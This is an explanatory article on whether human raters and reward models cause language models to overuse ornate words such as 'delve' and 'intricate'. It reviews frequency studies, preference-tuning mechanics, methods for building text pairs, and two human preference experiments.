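# Testing whether rater and reward model preferences cause language models to overuse ornate words

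## The overused words and the claim that raters caused them

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT use certain words far more often than people do in the same kind of text. Well-known examples are "delve", "intricate", "underscore" and "tapestry". The assistants run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. These programs learned to write from human text, so their overuse of these words needs an explanation.

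One explanation is that the overuse comes from raters, the people AI companies pay to judge which of two or more model responses is better. Companies train their models toward the responses that raters pick. If raters pick responses containing "intricate" slightly more often than responses without it, training could amplify that small preference until the model overuses the word. A variant of this explanation attributes the overuse to reward models, which learn from raters' choices to score responses and then replace the raters during training.

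A word counts as overused when an assistant uses it much more often than people do in the same kind of text. Many overused words are also ornate, meaning rarer or more formal than a plain alternative with nearly the same meaning. For example, "intricate" is more ornate than "detailed". Others are ordinary. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) compared six families of models with human authors, without choosing words by hand, and found that the overused words included "suggest" and "strategy".

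### How large the overuse is

The best early measurements of this overuse come from abstracts in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted the words in 26.7 million abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024, about a 68-fold increase. No discovery or world event explains this increase, whereas the COVID-19 variant explains the rise of "omicron".

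A rise in the overused words in published abstracts shows only that scientists' writing changed. To see whether a model would produce the words itself, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from the summaries. They later repeated the writing step with the newer GPT-4o-mini. The rates below are per million words.

| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, early 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
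|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183.17 | 23.01 |
| boasts | 0.11 | 1.15 | 5.37 | 0.61 |
| showcasing | 0.59 | 8.79 | 30.19 | 58.14 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163.04 | 316.14 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 60.39 | 1,048.94 |

For every word in the table, the 2024 rate lies between the human rate and the ChatGPT-3.5 rate, as we would expect if some authors used the model and most did not. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured changes in the vocabulary of more than 15 million abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They estimated that authors had run at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts through a language model.

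Scientific abstracts are a narrow kind of writing, and "tapestry" hardly belongs in them. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range in *Do LLMs write like humans?*. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including news stories, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts and film scripts. They gave a model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. OpenAI's GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, "intricate" at 119 times and "camaraderie" at 162 times. Ratios like these are easily inflated when people rarely use a word, but "tapestry" also appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations, even though the prompts covered many genres and each included a sample of the style to match.

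The overused words change over time. Between the two OpenAI models in the table, the rate of "delves" fell to an eighth while "underscores" rose seventeenfold. Juzek and Ward could not say whether the company had intervened, whether raters had begun to react against the words, or whether their own method had produced part of the difference. Published papers show similar changes. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI and found "delve" in 0.5% of those from 2021, 4.9% from 2024 and 2.1% from 2025. "Underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025 and was still climbing. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, likewise found that "delve", "realm" and "intricate" rose and then dropped in 2.5 million papers from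 other sources, while "underscore" kept rising. They also counted 199 words in significant decline, mostly short, plain ones such as "good" and "happen".

Authors who know the reputation of "delve" may delete it, so papers alone cannot show how often newer models use it. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) examined the output of 18 recent models directly, on 112 everyday tasks such as emails, essays and workplace messages. The median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than humans did. Because these tasks differ from writing scientific abstracts, the result does not rule out overuse in science. It does mean that the best-known examples of overuse belong mainly to models of 2023 and 2024, so an explanation has to fit those models and the raters who worked on them.

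### How developers make an assistant

An assistant comes out of several rounds of training, and each round is a place where a word habit could start.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers start with a network whose internal numbers are random and adjust them using an enormous body of text so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece. The result is a base model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model is generally not yet fit for practical use. If it is given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

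Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good example responses and train the model to imitate the responses. After this stage, the model answers questions instead of continuing them.

Preference tuning then pushes the model toward responses that people prefer. A rater sees two responses to a prompt and picks one. The two responses and a label for the one picked form a preference pair. Raters cannot read every response a model produces during training, so developers use the pairs to train a reward model. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant produced by these later rounds is called an instruct model.

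A rater's label says only "this one", while a reward model has to produce a number. The usual bridge between them is a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. The expression on the right is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its input is the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

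Suppose two summaries of a medical study differ in one word. Summary A describes "an intricate process" and summary B "a detailed process". The reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 1.0, a gap of 0.5. Since $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.607, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.607), or about 62%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 2 would give about 88%.

Training reverses this calculation by keeping the labels fixed and adjusting the scores until the rule fits the labels as well as possible. If raters saw a large number of pairs that differed only in such words and chose the ornate version 52.4% of the time, the best-fitting gap would be the natural logarithm of 52.4/47.6, or about 0.096. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports that 52.4% figure from a study in which people chose between abstracts with more and fewer overused words. An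 ideal reward model would therefore add roughly a tenth of a point to a response for its ornate words. No single rater would notice such a small bonus, but it would count in every comparison during training in which only one response had the words.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the preference pairs. This raises the probability of the response the rater picked relative to the one they rejected. The Bradley–Terry rule still applies, but it uses, instead of a reward model's score, a measure of how much more probable the response has become than it was before tuning. Meta used this method for Llama 3, a family of models that appears in several of the studies of word overuse.

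### The claim and its four links

The journalist Alex Hern proposed the theory that raters caused the overuse in April 2024. As Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, summarized it, AI companies send much of their rating work to countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary, and the raters there may have taught the models to favor it. Willison called this "a pretty solid theory". In their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward took up the broader idea that raters' preferences cause the overuse, but they treated dialect as a separate question because their first check of regional varieties of English did not support the dialect explanation.

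They had a different reason to suspect raters. Rating is hurried and badly paid work, and judging whether a response is accurate takes much longer than spotting educated vocabulary, so a rater in a hurry may treat the vocabulary as a sign of quality. On this account, raters' general liking for academic-sounding answers could have affected the models' scientific prose even if the raters never saw a scientific abstract.

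The timing of the overuse also fits the claim that raters caused it. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 stay close to human word use and that the instruct versions depart from it. In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward had a base and an instruct version of Llama 3.2 continue the same abstracts. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the instruct model's. Of 32 words that earlier researchers had singled out as overused, 28 were more common in the instruct model's text than in the base model's.

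This evidence places the change after pretraining, but it can't show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning caused it, because both happen between the base model and the instruct version being compared. Juzek and Ward argue that preference tuning is the more likely source because nobody has shown that fine-tuning on examples causes overuse. That argument relies on missing evidence, and much of the evidence in this field is unavailable to outsiders. Companies do not publish the details of their training, as Ward pointed out in Science Friday's *‘Delving’ Into The ‘Realm’ Of AI Word Choice* (2025), so outsiders can only infer who the raters were.

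The claim is really a chain of four links, and any of them can break while the others hold.

1. Raters favor the words. Between two equally good responses, they pick the one with "intricate" more than half the time. The link breaks if raters pay no attention to such words, or if they notice them and are put off.
2. The preference data record this. Real pairs differ in accuracy, length, tone and layout all at once, and a faint preference for a word may leave no trace among those larger differences. It certainly leaves none where both responses contain the word or neither does.
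3. The reward model learns it. The pattern may be too weak for the reward model to pick up, or the reward model may give the credit to something that tends to accompany the word, such as length.
4. Training magnifies it. The language model comes to use the words much more than raters' mild preference would suggest. If the penalty for straying from the starting point is strong, a faint preference stays faint.

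Under direct preference optimization, learning the preference and magnifying it happen in a single process, because the language model does the reward model's job.

The claim that raters caused the overuse depends heavily on training amplifying a small preference. A preference of 52.4% amounts to odds of about 11 to 10, while GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did. These figures come from different words and different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Juzek and Ward accept this. They think the preference is so slight that it has hidden the connection, which shows only once training has amplified it.

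The overuse can also start with the reward model, which may favor words that raters are indifferent to. Suppose raters prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers happen to contain more formal vocabulary. A reward model trained on their choices may add points for the vocabulary itself, even when the answer is not thorough. A test that finds ornate words raise a reward model's scores therefore does not show that anyone wanted those words.

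OpenAI has documented a case in which a reward favored particular words. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes this mainly to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other responses to the same problem. The habit then spread to responses outside that personality. The case supports the idea that a reward can spread a word through a model's output, but OpenAI offered no evidence that the preference began with human raters.

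### Other explanations

Something other than raters' taste in words could have started the overuse. It may come from pretraining text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on a related tic of style, names web copywriting and motivational posts as a plausible source, though nobody has measured their effect. The overuse may also come from the example responses in supervised fine-tuning, since a few examples can have a large effect. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces the stock characters in one open model's fiction to about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training data. Models may also pick up the habit from one another, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Or preference tuning may amplify a model's existing leanings, so that it frequently uses a word the base model only slightly favored, even though no rater cared about that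 word.

Raters could contribute to that sharpening without favoring ornate words as such. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reviews research on typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer, among texts of equal quality, those to which a language model assigns higher probability. Raters with this bias reward familiar phrasing, and training on their choices would make a model repeat its most probable wordings. It would use "intricate" more often where that was already the probable choice. Juzek and Ward expect several causes to act together, so evidence for one does not by itself count against the others.

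## Choosing the words and building the text pairs

To test whether raters favor ornate words, a researcher needs a list of such words and pairs of texts that differ in them. A list of overused words can include words that nobody would call ornate, or that a model overused by accident. A text containing "intricate" usually also differs from its partner in other ways that a rater might notice.

### Words that rose without explanation

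To make their 2024 list, Juzek and Ward started from the roughly 7,300 words whose frequency in PubMed abstracts had risen significantly between 2020 and 2024. Each of them read down from the largest percentage increase and struck out words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron" and "metaverse". They kept any word they disagreed about, and stopped once they had 50 words with no evident explanation.

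Next they looked for words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused, comparing the 9,953 abstracts it had written with the human originals. They kept only the words that passed both tests, which left 21 forms of 14 dictionary words: "delve" in four forms, "underscore" in three, "showcase" and "surpass" in two each, and one form each of "boast", "comprehend", "intricacy", "intricate", "garner", "emphasize", "realm", "groundbreaking", "advancement" and "align". Many of these have a plainer substitute, such as "understanding" for "comprehending", so the list is a reasonable starting point for a study of ornate words.

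It depends a good deal on judgment, though. One of the unexplained words was "mash", which had become ten times as common in PubMed. It is probably the acronym MASH, a name that liver specialists adopted in 2023 for a form of fatty liver disease. The comparison with ChatGPT removed it, but the example shows that two readers can easily miss an explanation from outside their own field. Stopping at a number other than 50 would also have given a different list.

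The evidence for some words is weak. ChatGPT-3.5 used "surpasses" six times in about 1.5 million words of output (4.03 times per million). The filter also misses any word that ChatGPT overuses but scientists edit out before publishing. Because the filter compares ChatGPT only with people, it can't show when in training the overuse began.

### Words that the instruct model added

For their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward dropped the manual reading and drew the list from their comparison of Llama 3.2's base and instruct versions, each of which had continued the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts. Software then labeled every word with its part of speech and reduced it to its dictionary form, so that "delves" and "delving" counted together. The words with the largest increases from base to instruct became candidates for words that preference tuning had promoted. Some of the results, in occurrences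 per million words:

| Word | Base | Instruct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1,663% |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 1,477% |

The percentages are very unstable. Of the 19 words in the published table, 14 have a base rate of 0.6 per million. The other base rates are 1.2, 2.4, 4.3 and 6.1, all close to whole multiples of 0.61, so a rate of 0.6 is apparently a single occurrence. If the base model had written "nuanced" twice, the increase would have been about 4,100%, and with three occurrences about 2,700%. The direction of the change is reliable, because the instruct model wrote the word about 90 times. But the ranking among such words is mostly luck, and a word that the base model never used has no percentage,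 because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

"Radar" is on the list by accident. Several of the sampled abstracts were about radar, and the instruct model used the word in its continuations while the base model did not. "Theanine", an amino acid found in tea, seems to be there for the same kind of reason. The labeling software also made errors. It labeled "nuanced" sometimes as an adjective and sometimes as a form of the verb "nuance", and it labeled "multifaceted" as a form of a nonexistent verb, "multifacete".

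Juzek and Ward strengthened this comparison by checking whether the words that rose in frequency from base to instruct were overused or were only returning to their normal human frequency. Of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more than the base model, it used 813 significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts.

To turn the list into a measure of whole texts, Juzek and Ward defined the LHF-Score, where LHF stands for "learning from human feedback". If $f_B(w)$ and $f_I(w)$ are the rates at which the base and instruct models use a word $w$, its score is the percentage increase divided by 1,000:

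$$\text{LHF}(w) = \frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{f_I(w) - f_B(w)}{f_B(w)} \times 100$$

A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, so any flaw in the percentages affects it. In the table, "necessitates" scores 1.48 and "nuanced" scores 8.34, so "Treatment necessitates a nuanced approach" would score 9.82 if its other words score about zero. "Treatment needs a careful approach" would then score close to zero. But "Radar treatment necessitates a nuanced approach" would score 12.41, because "radar" adds more than "necessitates" does.

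### The Triangulated Preference Shift

The Triangulated Preference Shift compares text from human authors, a base model and the instruct model made from it. Juzek and colleagues computed it on 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021, again using the first halves as prompts and the real second halves as the human text. They took 50 words from the same relative position in each continuation and recorded only whether a given word occurred there, so an abstract that mentions "radar" ten times counts once. They added 0.5 to every count so that no rate was zero.

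Call the shares of human, base and instruct stretches that contain a word $H$, $B$ and $I$. The word's score is

$$\text{TPS} = \min(I - H,\; I - B) - \max(0,\; B - H)$$

The instruct model has to use the word more often than both people and the base model do, and the score starts from the smaller of those two margins. The formula then subtracts any overuse the base model already showed compared with people. Suppose a word occurs in 10% of human stretches, 12% of base stretches and 20% of instruct stretches. The margins are 0.10 and 0.08, the base model's overuse is 0.02, and the score is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. If the word had occurred in 18% of base stretches, the score would be 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06, since most of the overuse would have come from pretraining.

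Hardly any of the highest-scoring items were ornate. Averaged over six model families (Falcon-3, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral, OLMo-2 and Yi-1.5), the top items were the "to" of infinitives, "these", "this", the preposition "to", and "furthermore". The top 20 also included "research", "study", the comma, "highlight" (13th) and "crucial" (20th).

The score is a difference between shares, so a rare word can't score high even if a model uses it far more often than people do. Even at GPT-4o-mini's rate, about fifty times the human rate, "intricate" would appear in at most 1.6% of 50-word stretches, compared with 0.03% for people. Its score would be under 0.016, far below the 0.052 for "crucial". Juzek and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is most sensitive to common words and suggest using ratios to catch rare ones.

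They also found that the overuse is concentrated in content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). When all words were counted, instruct models were closer to human usage than their base models in five of the six families. When only content words were counted, the pattern reversed in four families and weakened in the others. So later training brought the models' grammar closer to human usage but moved their vocabulary further from it.

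Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, used the same measure to compare model families. They scored all the text each model had written and divided the instruct model's total by the base model's. Falcon-3 had the highest ratio, at 1.73, followed by OLMo-2 at 1.42 and Gemma-3 at 1.41, while Llama-3.1 had a ratio of only 1.19. All six ratios were above 1, but this is weak evidence because the high-scoring words are by definition the ones that the instruct models use more. The spread between families is more informative, and suggests that the developers' later training differed in how much it changed word choice.

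Despite its name, the Triangulated Preference Shift cannot separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge. Any comparison of base and instruct models has the same limit.

Ming and colleagues looked up the origins of the favored words in Wiktionary and compared Germanic words with words from French and Latin. In most model families and word classes, the instruct models used a larger share of Romance words, such as "enhance" and "nuanced", than the base models did. This bears on ornateness because French words came into English through a ruling class and still tend to sound more formal. Ming and colleagues therefore suggest that training may have moved the models toward a "language of prestige".

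Llama was an exception, because its overall share of Romance words fell. The share rose among nouns and among adverbs, but these made up less of the instruct model's text, which outweighed the rise. Origin is also only a rough guide to ornateness, since "use", "very" and "study" are plain words that came through French.

Ranking words by ratio recovers the rarer ones. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini finish 100,000 half-sentences of English news and ranked words by the logarithm of the model's rate over the human rate. To limit chance results, he included only words that appeared in at least 20 of the model's continuations, and he smoothed the counts so that words absent from the human text still got a finite score. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones, and "revolutionize" in 59 and none. This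 measure is closer to what a study of ornate words needs, but someone still has to check the list, since "conservationist" also made the top ten. The comparison also had no base model, so it can't show when in training the overuse began.

### Asking a model to include or avoid the words

The simplest way to get a pair is to ask a model for one text that has the words and another that lacks them. Juzek and Ward did this for their 2024 experiment. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize short PubMed abstracts of 70 to 100 words, then write two new abstracts from each summary. For one, they gave the model four words picked at random from the 21 on the list and asked for an abstract using words like these. A script had the model revise until at least three of the 21 appeared. For the other, they told the model to avoid all 21 words, plus another 21 found by the same method.

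This gave 200 pairs. In well over half of them, the version with the words had "delve" in its first sentence. Juzek and Ward didn't want participants to guess the purpose of the study, so they used only 15 of these pairs and 15 others, choosing those in which the two versions were closest in length. They also made 30 comparison pairs in which neither version had the words.

A problem with this method is that a model told to use a word will add content to fit it. In one of Juzek and Ward's pairs, about blood pressure after spinal cord injuries, the version with the words says that the findings "surpass previous knowledge", a claim the other version doesn't make. The other version mentions damage from neurogenic shock, which the first leaves out. A rater who prefers either one may be judging the claims rather than the wording. Juzek and Ward came to the same view, writing that forcing "surpasses"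 into an abstract that isn't about exceeding or outperforming will naturally make it worse.

A less obvious problem with the same pair is that the supposedly plain version also contains overused words. It says that the findings "highlight the crucial role" of managing blood pressure and "emphasize the importance" of keeping it adequate, and "highlight", "crucial" and "emphasize" are all on the later lists of such words. So participants were partly choosing between two sets of overused words, which would shrink any preference the experiment could detect.

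### Choosing the extremes from many variants

For the 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward let the model write freely and then selected from its output. GPT-4o reduced 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords. From each set of keywords, the instruct version of Llama 3.2 wrote 500 abstracts of about 100 words, for 25,000 in all. Juzek and Ward discarded any shorter than 90 or longer than 110 words. Because "delve" had become notorious, they also discarded every abstract that contained any of the 21 words from their earlier list, which left 8,710 abstracts.

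They then found the variants with the highest and lowest LHF-Scores for each of the 50 originals. They kept the 30 pairs with the widest score gaps, matching the two versions in length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 and 104 words.

Nobody forced a word into these texts, so they read more naturally than the 2024 pairs. But no version contained any of the 21 removed words, which include "delve", "intricate", "underscores" and "realm", so the 52.4% preference concerns the less famous words that the instruct model uses more than the base model. Applying the result to "intricate" requires assuming that raters would have treated it like the other words before it had a reputation.

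A single use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average gap of 5.5 between the two versions, so keeping the pairs with the widest gaps favored those in which only one version used the word. The word's score depends on one occurrence in the base model's text, so chance helped decide which pairs people saw.

The model wrote each version of a pair separately, from keywords alone, so the two could differ in their findings or in the order of those findings. Certain words may also tend to appear with certain sentence patterns. If the model tends to write "nuanced" in abstracts that close with a confident statement about future research, then selecting abstracts for the word also selects for that kind of closing statement. Juzek and Ward read through their pairs and saw no clear pattern of this sort, but they could not rule it out.

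### Swapping a single word

A word-swapped pair avoids most of this. The researcher takes one text and changes only the chosen words, so the claims, order and layout stay the same. Juzek and Ward did not use this method in either experiment. It also has its own difficulties, which appear when "intricate" replaces "detailed" in a few ordinary sentences.

| With "detailed" | With "intricate" | What changes |
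|---|---|---|
| She gave a detailed account of the accident. | She gave an intricate account of the accident. | A thorough account becomes a complicated one. |
| Follow the detailed instructions below. | Follow the intricate instructions below. | The instructions now sound hard to follow. |
| Here's a detailed packing list for your trip. | Here's an intricate packing list for your trip. | The word is too formal for the occasion, and people rarely use it of lists. |
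| The door has detailed carvings. | The door has intricate carvings. | Very little, though "intricate carvings" is the more usual phrase. |

Raters may reject the intricate packing list because the word is misused rather than because it is ornate. Only the carvings come close to a fair test, and even there "intricate" has a slight advantage because it goes so well with "carvings." "Complex" is often a better plain substitute than "detailed," because cells can repair DNA through an intricate or complex process but hardly through a detailed one.

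Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, argue that a good replacement has to suit its sentence as well as match the old word's meaning. To measure how much meaning is lost, they replaced words in a set of news articles and tested a program trained to sort the articles by topic. Its accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 87.4% when a quarter of the words were replaced, and to 83.0% when all of them were. One or two swaps will hardly change the topic of a text, but they can change finer meaning that a topic classifier would not detect, as when thorough instructions become confusing ones.

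Replacing a plain word with an ornate one can also change the length of the text. Changing "a detailed" to "an intricate" adds two letters, too little to matter, but the difference is larger for pairs like "use" and "utilize" or "explore" and "delve into", especially if a response contains several swaps. Since length may influence both raters and reward models, a careful researcher would balance longer ornate words with some that are no longer than their plain counterparts.

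A rare word also lowers the probability that a language model gives to the whole sentence. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) compared sentences with common and rare words and found that those with rare words were much less likely. The models' accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones fell only slightly, by 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points in three base models. A rater with a typicality bias would mark down the ornate version because its word is improbable. If the rater also liked ornate words, the two preferences could cancel out, and the test would show no effect.

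A more basic limit of swaps is that they assume a model writes "underscore" where a person would have written "emphasize" or "highlight". Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025) checked this assumption against published abstracts in *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*. They collected thesaurus synonyms for 32 overused words and had GPT-4o-mini pick those that suited academic writing, since many, such as "surf" for "delve", did not. Then they compared frequencies in PubMed between 2020 and 2024.

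Use of the verb "underscore" rose by 766%, "emphasize" by 181% and "highlight" by 79%, while "stress" fell by 3%. If "underscore" had replaced its synonyms, they should have become rarer. Most of the other groups showed a similar pattern, with exceptions such as "important", which fell by 23% while "notable" rose by 264%. Galpin and colleagues conclude that the overused words are mainly additions. Abstracts now contain more statements about how important or thorough something is.

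If raters liked being told that a finding matters but didn't care whether the verb was "underscore" or "highlight", word-swapped pairs would show no preference, even though raters had caused both verbs to become more common. To detect this, a study also needs pairs in which one version contains a sentence such as "These results underscore the need for early treatment" and the other omits it. These pairs can't replace the word swaps, because they also differ in content and length.

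### Rewriting twice

Swapping words by hand is slow, and a study of reward models may need thousands of pairs. A language model can produce them quickly if told to make each response more ornate and change nothing else. But it still corrects spelling, tidies the layout and smooths awkward sentences, so the rewritten version may score higher for those reasons.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting everything twice. The model first rewrites a response to change the feature under test, then rewrites the result to change it back. The researcher throws away the original and compares the two rewrites. Both have been through the same model, so both have its corrections. For a plain response $y$ and a reward model $R$, the effect of ornate wording would be

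$$\delta = R(\text{ornate}(y)) - R(\text{plain}(\text{ornate}(y)))$$

where $\text{ornate}$ and $\text{plain}$ stand for the two rewriting instructions. For a response that is ornate to begin with, the order of the instructions is reversed. Averaging $\delta$ over many responses gives the estimate.

To check the method, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typing errors to the reviews that did. One badly misspelled review began "It wsa great to see" and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also fixed the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. A researcher comparing these two versions would conclude that the opening vowel had lowered the reward by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the text again to begin with "It", the spelling remained correct and the reward stayed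 at −5.6, so the measured effect was zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the effect measured with the double rewrite stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the single rewrite became less accurate.

The proof that this works rests on two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the feature's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption is easy to accept for typing errors, because GPT-4o fixes them whatever the instruction. It is doubtful for ornate words, because a model asked for more ornate prose may well also lengthen sentences and add flourishes, and one asked for plainer prose may do the opposite. Those changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they would not cancel. Reber and colleagues concede that there is no objective standard for the quality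 of a rewrite and that someone has to read the results and judge. A study of words could reduce the problem by letting the model change only words on a fixed list and rejecting any rewrite that changes anything else.

It also matters which version of a pair was written first. Reber and colleagues point out that adding a feature to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it. The same is true of word swaps made by hand. A writer who chose "intricate" probably had a sentence that suited it, so replacing it with "detailed" tends to make the plain version worse. Starting from "detailed" makes the ornate version worse instead. A study that swaps in only one direction will therefore bias its results toward the original wording.

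### Ornate words and jargon

Technical jargon and ornate words are easy to confuse because both sound learned. A technical term such as "homeostasis" names something specific, usually has no short everyday equivalent, and may be unknown to readers outside the field. An ornate word such as "underscore" is familiar to most educated readers and no more precise than "stress". Raters could easily like one kind and dislike the other, since a rater impressed by "intricate" may be annoyed by a term they have to look up.

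Word lists drawn from published papers tend to mix formal words with specialized ones. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that both kinds have become more common in scientific writing since the release of ChatGPT, while broad, neutral expressions have become less common.

Text pairs can mix them too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to study jargon and other features. One prompt asked GPT-4o for "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon" to suit a technically proficient audience. The prompt for the return rewrite asked it to replace technical terms with "simple, commonly used language" that a non-expert could follow.

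In their example, a plain response says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The rewritten response says that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat in fat cells. Most of this is jargon, but "facilitates" is an ornate word for "helps", and a request for simple language would remove it along with the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the jargon more often than people did, but pairs like this one cannot show how either would respond to ornate words alone. Testing that requires keeping the technical terms the same in both versions, as in "exercise facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "exercise helps maintain hemodynamic homeostasis".

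## Asking people which version they prefer

In two experiments, Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of scientific abstracts and asked which version they preferred. The main result of each experiment is the skew, the share of choices that went to the version with more of the listed words. A skew of 50% means no preference.

### The first experiment

For the 2024 experiment, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants for online studies. The participants were 31 years old on average and earned about $15 an hour. Each saw 20 pairs of abstracts and clicked the version they preferred, with the left and right positions set at random.

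Only five of the 20 pairs compared a version containing the listed words with one without them. In another ten, included for comparison, neither version had any of the listed words. The rest were a warm-up pair, two checks of English ability and two attention checks, which had an instruction to click the left button in the middle of the text.

Juzek and Ward excluded everyone who failed an attention check or rated fewer than ten pairs, along with any rating made implausibly fast. This left 607 of about 1,000 possible ratings of the test pairs, or roughly 20 per pair. The sample was much smaller than they had planned, and they had not expected to lose so many at that rate of pay.

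Overall, participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). If the words made no difference, a gap at least this large between the test pairs and the comparison pairs would still occur about 17% of the time, and the usual threshold for significance is below 5%.

Juzek and Ward then looked separately at the 15 test pairs in which the version with the words used "delve" in its first sentence, and at the other 15. They used a regression to estimate how often people chose the version without the words. The estimate was 0.500 for the comparison pairs, an even split. It was 0.082 higher for the "delve" pairs (p = 0.023) and 0.017 lower for the other test pairs (p = 0.651).

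The paper describes the model as a logistic regression, whose coefficients would normally be log odds. On that scale, 0.500 would mean a 62% preference, but the paper treats it as no preference, so the coefficients are evidently plain proportions. The preference was therefore about 42% for abstracts that opened with "delve" and about 52% for the others. Participants disliked the first kind, but these data don't show whether they liked the second.

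Juzek and Ward gave the contrast more weight in a university news article about the study, where Juzek said participants had reacted "much more negatively" to "delve" than to the other buzzwords. The difference between the two groups is significant (p = 0.03), but there are reasons to treat it as tentative. The regression was an exploratory addition to the planned analysis, and it accounted for differences between pairs but not for each person rating up to five of them. The disliked abstracts also contained at least two other listed words, so "delve" may not be the only reason people disliked them.

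The word "delve" also appeared in the other group. One abstract in that group, on signaling in bacteria, ends by recommending a molecule as a tool for "delving into the intricate mechanisms" involved. As in the blood-pressure pair, the competing version also used ornate words, such as "crucial" and "innovative".

### The second experiment

For their 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people on Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% of the participants were in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30.

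The instructions asked participants which alternative they preferred overall and added, "Some of the items are hard, do the best you can!" Each person saw 25 pairs, and this time 20 of them tested the words. Each of those 20 pairs had one abstract with many of the words that the instruct version of Llama 3.2 had added (a high LHF-Score) and one with few. Juzek and Ward included no comparison pairs because they thought the differences were too subtle for anyone to guess the purpose of the study.

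Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants: 158 for failing the attention checks, 18 for repeatedly answering too fast and 11 for rating fewer than ten pairs. The cutoff for answering too fast was lenient, at 40% of an estimated minimum reading time, or about 15 seconds for two 105-word abstracts. They kept 4,039 ratings from the remaining 213 people, about 19 per person, with at least 125 for each of the 30 pairs.

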